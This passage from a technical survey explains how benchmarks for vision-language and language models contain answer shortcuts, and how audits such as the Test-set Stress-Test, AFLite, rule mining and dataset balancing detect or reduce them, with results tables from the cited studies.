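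Many newer benchmarks have no training set, so researchers test an existing model on the questions without the image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses four versions of each item: the full item, the item without its image, the item without its question, and the answer options alone. Comparing the four scores helps locate a cue.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 visual tasks, is an example of a good result. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. A single blind attempt could not have separated luck from a reliable cue, but over three blind attempts the model passed 67 tasks at least once and only four every time, which suggests that most of the passes were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

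Many benchmarks do much worse. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six widely used benchmarks and found that, on average, they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess than when it was simply asked the question. A blind test that asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how much of a benchmark can be answered without the images.

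An average score can also hide shortcuts. On *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about video, GPT-5.4 scored only 5.8 points above random guessing overall when it wasn't shown the video, but 31.7 points above on one type of question and about 15 points below on two others. In the same test on a sample of 12 similar benchmarks, scores ranged from 2 points below guessing to 42 points above.

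Pooling several models can overstate the share of questions that contain a cue, because the chance that at least one model guesses correctly grows with the number of models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models correctly answered 2,190 of 4,751 image questions without the image, or 46%. If five models guessed independently on questions with four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time.

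A more basic weakness of blind tests is that they measure what existing models can already answer without the image, but not what those models could learn to answer from regularities in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* with VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how many chairs a room contains or how large it is. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions that they had generated from other rooms with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score with the videos rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1 out of 100, but its score without them rose almost as much, by 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7.

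### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues' audit, the Test-set Stress-Test, looks for such regularities before a benchmark is released. It trains a model on the test set itself but never scores a question with a model that has trained on that question:

1. Divide the test questions at random into k groups, or folds, usually five.
2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, options and correct answers in all but one of the folds. Brown and colleagues use Qwen2-7B.
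3. Give the trained model the questions in the remaining fold and score each answer.
4. Repeat until every fold has been left out once.
5. Score the same language model on the same questions without any training, and subtract.

For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, it is a measure that gives more credit the closer the estimate is. The held-out score of question x is its bias score, s(x), and the difference from the untrained model's score, s₀(x), is

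Δs(x) = s(x) − s₀(x)

If the untrained model gives the correct option a probability of 0.25 and the trained one gives it 0.70, the bias score is 0.70, and 0.45 of that comes from patterns in the other questions. Averaging over all the questions gives the results for the whole benchmark. Brown and colleagues calculated the gains in the last column before rounding:

| Benchmark | Questions about | Untrained | Trained on the other folds | Gain |
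|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Videos of rooms | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | Counts, positions and depth in images | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | Images, selected to require vision | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | Videos of many kinds | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | University subjects | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

An ordinary blind test would not have distinguished VSI-Bench from MMStar. Before training, the model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, both close to chance. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

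The two tests also differ on MMMU, but in the other direction. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, yet Qwen2-7B gained almost nothing from training on the other folds. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired in pretraining. However, when scored by plain accuracy, the gain on MMMU is 5.4 points instead of −0.7, so MMMU's apparent advantage over MMStar depends on the scoring method. The gain on CV-Bench is also uncertain, varying from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs and different folds.

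Splitting a benchmark into folds can create a cue. Several VSI-Bench questions can be about the same video, so a model may train on some of them and use their answers on the rest. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a scene in one fold, the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the learnable patterns hold across scenes.

The whole audit of VSI-Bench took 36 minutes on one graphics processor. A low gain doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

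### The cues and where they come from

Counting the answers reveals some of the cues. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 such questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

To find out which cues matter most, Brown and colleagues built a second audit from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It receives a short list of features for each question instead of the text, and the audit measures how much each feature contributes to the predictions. For questions about an object's size, the forest relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object in the other folds. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model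 can estimate a dishwasher's size well without seeing it. This does not work for ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. On size questions, the forest scored 61.4, compared with 29.9 for a baseline that uses only the frequency of answers. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) describes a similar check, in which average object and room sizes were enough to answer a significant portion of VSI-Bench.

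The features in a hand-built audit can accidentally leak the correct answer. Brown and colleagues excluded one such feature, which measured how often the correct answer to a question had been the answer for the same pair of objects, because computing it requires the correct answer. They suggest testing for such leaks by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and checking that no feature changes.

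The two benchmarks with the largest gains produce their questions from templates. VSI-Bench has 953 questions about object size that differ only in the object's name. A model that trains on four-fifths of them sees many examples of each common object and can use the name to recall the answers. By contrast, MMMU's questions cover 30 university subjects, and knowing the answer about one painting or circuit helps little with the next. Templates also let anyone generate as much training data as they like with the same regularities, as Brown and colleagues did with their 10,000 questions. A developer can therefore teach a model the cues without seeing the test set.

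Templates do not have to produce cues. CLEVR also uses templates, but its generator can balance the scenes and the answers. VSI-Bench's designers started from recordings of real rooms, so they could not change the sizes of objects such as dishwashers.

### Removing the most predictable questions

A designer who finds a cue can rewrite questions, collect more varied ones or delete the worst ones. Deletion needs no new data, and researchers have automated it. Most work on automated deletion builds on AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of common-sense language problems. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) explains the method and tests it on other datasets.

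AFLite first trains a language model on a small sample, uses it to convert every other example into a list of numbers, and discards the sample. It then splits the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, it trains a simple linear classifier on one part and predicts the labels of the rest. The predictability score of example i is

p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i

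AFLite deletes the examples with the highest scores, provided that they exceed a threshold, and starts again with the rest.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The accuracy of the language model RoBERTa fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Having less training data explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% with a random training set of the same size. Filtering in several rounds lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of examples in a single pass with a single model, which left RoBERTa at 72.1%.

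Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. AFLite's classifiers use the whole input, so an example can score high because it contains a cue or because it is easy even without one, and AFLite deletes both kinds.

Brown and colleagues adapt the method in what they call Iterative Bias Pruning. The designer sets a total number of questions to remove, B, a batch size, b, and a threshold, τ:

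1. Run the Test-set Stress-Test on the current questions to get a bias score for each.
2. Stop if no score is above τ.
3. Delete the b questions with the highest scores, or fewer if that would exceed B.
4. Go back to step 1 unless B questions are gone.

The audit differs from AFLite mainly in using only the text, so a question does not get a high score just because it is easy to answer from the image. Designers can also rank the questions by Δs(x), which targets patterns in the test set and excludes the language model's prior knowledge.

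An invented example shows why step 1 has to be repeated. Suppose 100 counting questions have the answer "2" in 55 cases, "3" in 30 and "4" in 15, and the audit always predicts the most common answer. A single pass that deletes 40 questions takes all of them from the "2" group:

| | Answer "2" | Answer "3" | Answer "4" | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55 | 30 | 15 | 55% |
| 40 deleted in one pass | 15 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
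| 40 deleted in batches of 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 42% |

The single pass has mostly replaced one cue with another. When items are deleted in batches, an audit after 30 deletions shows that "3" has become the most common answer, so the last ten deletions are items with that answer.

Brown and colleagues evaluated the pruning using the vision-blind gap, which is a model's score with the video minus its score without it. A larger gap means the questions better separate a model that can see the video from one that cannot. For the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, the gap on all of VSI-Bench was 12.4 points. Pruning 54% of the questions, separately within each question type, raised it to between 14.1 and 14.7. Deleting the same number at random left it between 12.2 and 12.4.

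A milder version ranked questions only within the multiple-choice and numerical formats and removed 19.5% of the questions. The average bias score of the remaining questions fell, but the gap stayed at 12.4. A lower audit score alone does not show that pruning has worked, because the procedure deletes the questions that score as predictable on that audit.

Deleting 100 questions from MMMU, where the audit had found few learnable patterns, changed another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range that random deletions produced. This was expected, although the same model's gap also barely changed on a pruned VSI-Bench.

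Different audits also select different questions to delete. The language model's top 200 questions in VSI-Bench and the random forest's top 1,000 had 68 in common, compared with about 39 expected for random selections of those sizes. Neither list can therefore be treated as the definitive set of questions with shortcuts. Replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B also changed about 40% of the top 1,000.

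### VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues made VSI-Bench-Debiased, the pruned version of VSI-Bench that other researchers now use, by writing a separate filter for each question type instead of using this algorithm. The filters use only statistics of the answers. The filter for object sizes, for example, measures how close the answer is to the average for that kind of object. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

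| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Random 54% removed | – | – | 12.4 on average |

The lower blind score is close to guaranteed, because the filters delete questions with typical answers, which a model without the video is most likely to get right. The random control makes the wider gap more informative. Based on these averages, seeing the video added only about 9 points on the deleted questions, compared with 16.7 on those that remain, so the filters did find questions on which vision mattered less.

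The gap also widened from 19.2 to 26.0 points for Cambrian-S, a model designed for spatial reasoning, while random deletion produced a gap of 19.4. For the five other models that Brown and colleagues tested, the gap changed by −0.5 to +2.2 points. Those models had lower blind scores to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

Some shortcuts remain after pruning, since fine-tuning raised LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score on the debiased questions by 11.7 points, from 20.3 to 32.0. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the Test-set Stress-Test on the pruned benchmark, and they acknowledge that pruning can introduce new patterns in the answers.

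Pruning also changed what the benchmark measures. The filters removed 2.3% of the easy questions about relative direction, 85.7% of the medium ones and 68.9% of the hard ones, so the share of easy questions in this type rose from 22% to 55%. Only 54 medium questions are left, which gives a model's score on them a margin of error of about ±13 points. Brown and colleagues therefore present VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate test rather than a replacement. *ReTAC* (2026) reports the unweighted average of its eight task scores, so a task's size doesn't affect its weight. A change in the mix of difficulty levels within a task can still affect the result unless the levels are also weighted equally.

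Comparing a model's scores on the two versions can mislead for the same reason. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports two models whose scores dropped by 6.3 points on the debiased version, to 56.4 and 57.0, and interprets the small drop as evidence of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a general-purpose model with a low blind score, also lost 6.3 points in Brown and colleagues' tests. A drop of that size could occur because the remaining questions are harder. Reporting the blind scores on both versions would give better evidence.

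Deleting questions cannot correct wrong answers either. *ReVSI* (2026) instead re-annotated VSI-Bench's rooms by hand, after finding that the automatic measurements of floor area were often less accurate. *Cambrian-P* (2026) warns that models fine-tuned on VSI-Bench-style data may do worse on the new version because its annotations follow different conventions, so a lower score there does not necessarily indicate a shortcut.

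### When filtering goes too far

Some designers delete every question that a model answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues use three models and delete a question if any of them gets it right. This eliminated 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the model rankings on two of them.

Much of the deletion results from lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one of them would be right on 49% of the questions. The procedure also keeps questions that each model first guessed wrong, which lowers the models' later scores. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1's score with the images present fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues accept that the new scores are useful only for comparing the three models with each other.

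Removing questions that a model can answer from the text creates a new cue. *OVO-S-Bench* filtered its questions this way, and on two of the remaining question types GPT-5.4 scored about 10% without the video, compared with 25% for guessing. The most plausible option in the remaining questions is usually wrong, so a model that learned to avoid it would do better than chance without seeing the video.

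### Cues that need both the image and the question

Like CLEVR's half-image rule, some cues escape every blind test because they involve the hidden part of the input. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a doctored version of SNLI. They add one code word to each of the two sentences in an example, and only the combination identifies the label:

| | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
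|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence has A | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| First sentence has C | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| First sentence has E | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Every code word occurs equally often with each label, so it doesn't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can use the code words to get every answer right without understanding either sentence. In the real SNLI, a classifier that read only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which should be of little use on its own, raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the examples the classifier had got wrong.

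In *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021), Dancette, Cadène and colleagues searched for such combinations in VQA v2, the dataset that Goyal and colleagues balanced with pairs of photographs. They used an object detector to list what each image contains, then recorded every training example as a set of question words, objects and an answer, without word order or positions. A search program found the sets that occurred about eight or more times and turned them into rules. The researchers kept each rule that gave the right answer in at least 30% of the training examples it applied to.

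One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. Where it applies, it is right for 98% of 667 training examples and 99% of 291 validation examples. It fails when someone asks what sport people are playing on the field in the background and the answer is soccer. The search produced about 1.12 million rules, and roughly 90% of them combined words with objects. Balancing the questions against the images did not remove these cues.

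The rules make it possible to build a harder test from existing data. The counterexamples are the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer, and the easy questions are the 147,681 for which at least one rule is right:

| Model | All questions | Counterexamples | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules combined | 42.3% | 0% | 61.1% |
| Question-only network | 44.1% | 11.6% | 58.6% |
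| UpDown (attention over detected objects) | 63.5% | 33.9% | 76.7% |
| ViLBERT (pretrained transformer) | 67.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |

UpDown and ViLBERT each lost about 29 points on the counterexamples. Shortcuts probably don't explain all of this loss, because the counterexamples also have rarer answers and may be harder in other ways. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that blind baselines can show that a cue exists but not that a particular model uses it.

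The models' mistakes are better evidence that they use shortcuts. For some rules, UpDown and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer every time the rule applied, even when that answer was wrong. One of these rules answers "skateboarding" to questions containing "what sport" if a skateboard is visible. It applies to 31 validation questions and is wrong for four of them, and both models made the same four mistakes. The question-only network gave that answer to none of the 31, so the models must have used the image to make the mistakes. Dancette and colleagues chose these rules because they matched the models best, so the examples show that such shortcuts occur but not how common they are.

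Seven training methods designed to reduce bias had little effect on the counterexamples, where the best gained half a point. They had gained 5 to 20 points on VQA-CP, a version of the data whose answer frequencies differ between training and testing. Most of these methods target cues in the question alone.

### Editing the input and asking again

Counterexamples differ from other questions in many ways, so a cleaner test edits one item and changes only the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* applies this test to models that judge which step caused an AI agent to fail. It moves a cue to another step and leaves the actual error in place, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. Recolouring the objects in a generated scene is the same kind of edit.

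Another approach is to test the same skill several times. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout. For every original, at least one of five earlier models had made at least one error in four attempts.

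The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

Occasional random mistakes could explain most of the five models' inconsistency, so the fall from about 97% to 86% is not by itself evidence of shortcuts. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get at least one of four answers wrong in about 11% of cases.

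Whether variants reveal a shortcut depends on how the generator sets the cue in each one. Suppose a learner makes the intended inference but slips on 10% of yes/no items, which makes it as accurate as the colour rule that is right for 90% of them. If the generator picks a new random colour for each variant, the colour rule gets all four right only 6% of the time, compared with 66% for the learner that reasons. If the variants keep the original's colour and answer, the colour rule gets either all four right or all four wrong, so it passes 90% of the families and beats the learner that reasons.

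## What balancing cannot remove, and what cleaner training data achieves

Balancing a test set makes its scores more informative, because a model can no longer score well by following the cue. Balancing a training set is meant to change what the model learns. Either can work without the other. A test set in which colour no longer predicts the answer exposes a model that relies on colour but doesn't improve it, and a model trained on balanced data can still learn a cue that the designers missed.

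Researchers, mostly those who work on language, disagree about how far balancing can remove shortcuts. Their arguments apply only partly to generated benchmarks, whose designers know how each answer was produced.

### When no single feature may predict the answer

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input gives any information about the answer. For every feature x_i and every answer y in the set of possible answers Y,

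p(y | x_i) = 1 / |Y|

In film reviews, for example, the word "amazing" usually goes with a positive opinion. That correlation is useful for sorting reviews. But a competent reader also understands "not amazing" and sarcasm, so Gardner and colleagues treat the correlation as spurious in a test of language understanding.

Real datasets miss this standard because the people who write or choose the examples have habits. Gardner and colleagues model those habits as rejection sampling, the same operation that CLEVR's generator uses to even out its answers, but here it creates the imbalance. Suppose a feature occurs equally often with "yes" and "no", and someone discards each "no" example that contains it with probability r. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the share of "yes" answers is

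p(yes | feature) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. To detect such a bias, they compare the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ expected without bias, given n examples that contain the feature:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The table applies this test to the 52.6% cue:

| Examples with the feature | Expected share of "yes" | Typical chance variation | Expected z |
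|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.6% | ±5.0 points | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | ±1.6 points | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 52.6% | ±0.5 points | 5.3 |

Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Because they ran so many tests, they counted a word as an artefact only if its z reached about 5. The cue in the table would therefore go undetected at 1,000 examples but be detected at 10,000, and more artefacts become detectable as a dataset grows. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change how strong the cue is.

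Designers of generated benchmarks can use the same arithmetic to tell whether an imbalance comes from chance or from a flaw in the generator. If 53% of the scenes with a red object have the answer "yes", they can generate another 100,000 scenes and check whether the imbalance shrinks, as it would if it were due to chance, or persists.

A detectable cue may barely help a learner. With 100,000 examples, a share of 50.8% is enough to pass the threshold, but a model that relied on that cue would beat guessing by less than a percentage point. Gardner and colleagues tested whether cues affect models by giving them a single word as the whole input. For each SNLI label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest evidence of a link to it and the 50 with the weakest. Average confidence in the label was 8 to 15 points higher for the first group. That group includes near-perfect cues as well as weak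 ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much the weak ones matter.

### Pairs of features and the whole input

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing single words leaves pairs of words as cues. In their example training set, "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise the four pairs. It may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it has no basis for labelling "good" on its own.

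Balancing the pairs as well creates the opposite problem. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ. Their table adds a second copy of the data, marked with a star, in which every label is reversed:

| Bits | Label in the original data | Label with a star in front |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

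In the original data, neither bit alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. Adding the starred copy makes each pair of bits occur once with each label, so a model that sees only the bits can do no better than guess. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that no model could now learn the function.

That conclusion holds only if the star carries no information. If the star is part of the input, the model can treat it as a third bit with the value 1, and the exclusive-or of all three bits gives every label correctly. Balancing the pairs has therefore moved the signal to combinations of three.

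Their general argument doesn't depend on the star. The longest combination of features in any dataset is a complete input. To balance complete inputs, a designer would have to include each one with every possible answer, which would leave nothing to learn. In a benchmark with one correct answer per item, most of those answers would also be wrong. Some combinations must therefore stay predictive. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any level of balancing can remove every spurious cue and keep enough of the signal.

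They also doubt that such a level would be desirable. People rely on default assumptions when a question leaves out the context, for example that "the president" means the current one, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data would never learn those defaults. This objection applies to balancing training sets, not test sets, and it has little force for random coloured shapes, which have no real-world defaults to learn.

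### Choosing which combinations to break

Counting how often a feature goes with each answer doesn't reveal whether the feature affects the answer. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022), a reply to Gardner and colleagues, illustrates the difference with invented restaurant reviews. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the opinion expressed. If "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are all equally common, no single word predicts the opinion, yet changing either part of the phrase reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

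The designer of a generated benchmark can check whether an object's colour matters by changing it and rerunning the program that computes the answers. That program is a complete description of how the answers are determined. Nobody has such a description of how words determine an answer in natural language.

The question "Is there a red cube?" shows how this helps. Suppose each scene contains six random objects, and the designer picks scenes so that half of the answers are "yes". A model that says "yes" whenever it sees anything red answers every "yes" scene correctly. It also answers correctly for the 58% of "no" scenes that contain nothing red. It therefore scores 79% without checking the shape of any object, even though the answers are balanced.

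To meet Gardner and colleagues' standard here, the designer would have to exclude every scene without a red object, since the answer to those is always "no". Scenes with two objects are enough to do it:

| Scene | Colours | Shapes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube and blue sphere | One red, one blue | One cube, one sphere | Yes |
| Red sphere and blue cube | One red, one blue | One cube, one sphere | No |

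The two scenes differ only in which colour goes with which shape, which is what the question asks about. So for this question, balancing at the right level can remove the single-attribute cues and keep the signal. But if every scene followed this pattern, a model could look for the blue sphere instead of the red cube, and the designer would need further scenes to break that link. The designer can see from the program which combination has to stay predictive, but not all the others that might predict the answer by accident.

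Such scenes are better for testing than for training. A model trained only on them would never see a scene without a red object, a case that should be easy.

Designers who make these contrasts by editing scenes also need to vary the edits. Gardner and colleagues calculate that, under strong assumptions, edits remove single-feature cues if they change the answer about half of the time. They then examined two datasets that people had edited. In one, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the edits typically changed the answer 43% of the time, and almost no word in the edited questions detectably predicted the answer. In the other, a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the words predicted the labels much as before. This is probably because an editor who makes a positive review negative replaces "amazing" with, say, "awful", so each word keeps its usual label. Recolouring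 the only red cube in a scene has the same weakness, because it always turns "yes" into "no" and leaves red associated with "yes". Turning the cube into a sphere also changes the answer, but leaves red in the scene.

### Balancing thousands of words at once

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested whether balanced training data produce less biased models. They gave every training example a weight, chosen so that thousands of individual words would predict the label as little as possible, and trained models on the weighted data. The datasets were SNLI, the similar MNLI, QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) and QQP (are two questions duplicates?). The table shows how far the labels that go with a word, or with two adjacent words, differ on average from an even or overall distribution:

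| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 points | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| MNLI | 2.2 | 8.4 | – | – |

On MNLI, which had little bias to begin with, the weighting made single words more predictive, so Serrano and colleagues didn't train models on it. On the other three datasets, the weighting made single words less predictive but word pairs more predictive, as Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument would suggest.

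Serrano and colleagues measured the effect on models by comparing accuracy on test examples where a word appears with its usual label and examples where it appears with another. Models that started from the pretrained network RoBERTa were still significantly more accurate with the usual labels on SNLI and QQP, although the statistical evidence was weaker than before balancing. On QNLI, the weighting left no detectable bias in these models. Networks trained from scratch remained biased on all three datasets. Serrano and colleagues report these results as significance levels, which show that some bias survived but not how much the balancing removed.

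The word pairs are one possible cause, and a lack of variety is another. In SNLI's training set, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. To stop the word from predicting the label, a weighting scheme would have to count each of those 13 about 364 times as much as a contradiction. The training set would still contain only 13 different examples of "nobody" without a contradiction, whereas a generator can produce thousands of new ones.

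### Adding exceptions and adding combinations

Eulig and colleagues used their generator, DiagViB-6, to measure how many exceptions to a cue a network needs in training to stop relying on it. In each experiment, the network predicts an attribute with three values, and a second attribute, also with three values, serves as the cue. In one experiment, the network has to recognise digit shapes, and each shape is paired with its own hue. The training set always has 43,740 images, and the test images contain pairings that were rare or absent in training.

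When every training image followed the cue, ResNet-18 got none of the test images right, because it had learned hue instead of shape. When 5% of the training images broke the pattern, its accuracy rose to 98%. With 10% or more, the network avoided shortcuts for every attribute except texture, which it recognised poorly even without a competing cue. Full balance was therefore unnecessary in these simple images, but 5% is still a fair number of exceptions, about 365 images of each of the six unusual pairings if the generator spreads them evenly.

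Adding a few new pairings helped much less when the network was tested on pairings it had never seen. When ResNet-18 had to recognise an object's size and each size came in only one hue in training, its accuracy on unseen pairings was 1%. This rose to 19%, 42% and 53% as Eulig and colleagues added one, two and three of the six missing pairings. When the task was to recognise shape and position was the cue, the network still relied on position after three additions. Part of the difference from the 5% experiment is that the test there used pairings that had occurred in training.

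In a further experiment, Eulig and colleagues showed two of the three shapes in two hues each and the third in only one. ResNet-18 showed little sign of ignoring hue for the third shape, as a person who saw that it didn't matter for the other two probably would. They also ran the experiment with each of the four other attributes as the cue. On average across the five cues, accuracy on the third shape was only 2 points higher than when every shape had a fixed value of the cue, with a standard deviation of 5 points. None of the other networks they tested gained more than 3 points on shape. Designers therefore can't expect balancing some values of an attribute to help with the rest.

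Eulig and colleagues don't recommend the usual remedy, recolouring the training images at random, because it teaches a network to ignore colour altogether. A network for a benchmark like CLEVR has to report colour for some questions and ignore it for others.

In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on questions about photographs. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of questions whose answer is common for a given cue. As that share grew, accuracy on questions with rare answers fell substantially. Accuracy on questions with common answers levelled off once those questions made up about 30% of the training data, so replacing many of them with rare cases reduced that accuracy only slightly.

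### Training language models on cleaner stories

Language models can also learn shortcuts from generated stories. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a typical story, one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the model must then say where the absent character thinks the object is.

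They first looked for shortcuts by asking a language model to propose simple rules and testing each rule as a short program. Four of eight benchmarks failed this audit. In ExploreToM, for example, naming the only room or the last container mentioned in the story correctly answers 87% of the questions, with no need to consider anyone's beliefs.

Zhong and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM and tested them on another benchmark, Hi-ToM. In supervised training, the models learned from the correct answers alone. In reinforcement learning, they wrote out their reasoning and were rewarded if the final answer was right.

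| Model | Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 49.5% | 38.5% |
| 3B | Supervised | 96.4% | 32.5% |
| 3B | Reinforcement learning | 93.2% | 31.3% |
| 7B | None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| 7B | Supervised | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| 7B | Reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 35.3% |

All four trained models scored above 93% on ExploreToM but did worse on Hi-ToM than before training. The larger model's advantage was evident on a cleaner benchmark but not on ExploreToM.

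In another experiment, they trained the 7B model on OpenToM, which had passed the audit:

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Supervised | 83.1% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

ToMATO had also passed the audit, so it is better evidence of transfer. Reinforcement learning raised the score there by 3 points, while supervised training lowered it by 11. Clean data alone were therefore not enough, since whether the model improved on new questions depended on the training method. The improvement on ExploreToM is harder to interpret because a model can score well there with simple rules.

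Zhong and colleagues attribute the poor transfer from ExploreToM to its shortcuts. That is plausible, but the two experiments used different stories and different transfer tests, and Hi-ToM has a severe shortcut of its own. Training on two versions of the same stories, one with the shortcuts and one without, would isolate their effect.

They also had language models grade the written reasoning for logical consistency on a scale from 0 to 10. The grade fell from 4.5 to 1.0 after reinforcement learning on ExploreToM, but rose from 4.2 to 8.3 after the same training on OpenToM. The model trained on ExploreToM had apparently learned to answer with hardly any reasoning, although its answers were nearly always right.

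"Clean" here means only that the audit found no strong shortcut. To count as strong, a rule had to beat guessing or the most common answer by at least 20 points, so the audit could miss weaker cues. When Zhong and colleagues changed a few words in OpenToM stories so that the correct answer changed, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.0% for the model trained with supervision and from 89.1% to 81.2% for the one trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the edited stories were ambiguous, which accounts for part of the drop. The rest suggests that even the reinforcement-learning model still relied partly on cues the audit missed.

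### Methods that remove one shortcut

Researchers can also change the training method, rather than the data, to discourage a known shortcut. Si and colleagues built VQA-VS to check whether such methods also help with other shortcuts. It has nine test sets, each for a different cue, such as the type of question, a keyword, an object in the image or a combination of these. Each set contains questions whose answers are rare for that cue. The models train on ordinary, unbalanced data.

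The table compares the attention model UpDown, two debiasing methods applied to it (LMH and SSL), and LXMERT, a model pretrained on images and text. LMH discourages a model from relying on the question type, and SSL adds a second training task meant to balance the data. The last column shows results on VQA-CP, the older benchmark that most of these methods target.

| Model | Ordinary test | Question-type cue | Keyword-and-object cue | Average of nine cues | VQA-CP |
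|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 65.2% | 32.4% | 54.3% | 46.8% | 41.6% |
| UpDown with LMH | 56.9% | 33.4% | 51.1% | 45.9% | 52.0% |
| UpDown with SSL | 64.8% | 31.4% | 52.9% | 45.6% | 57.6% |
| LXMERT | 72.2% | 36.5% | 62.5% | 53.7% | 47.2% |

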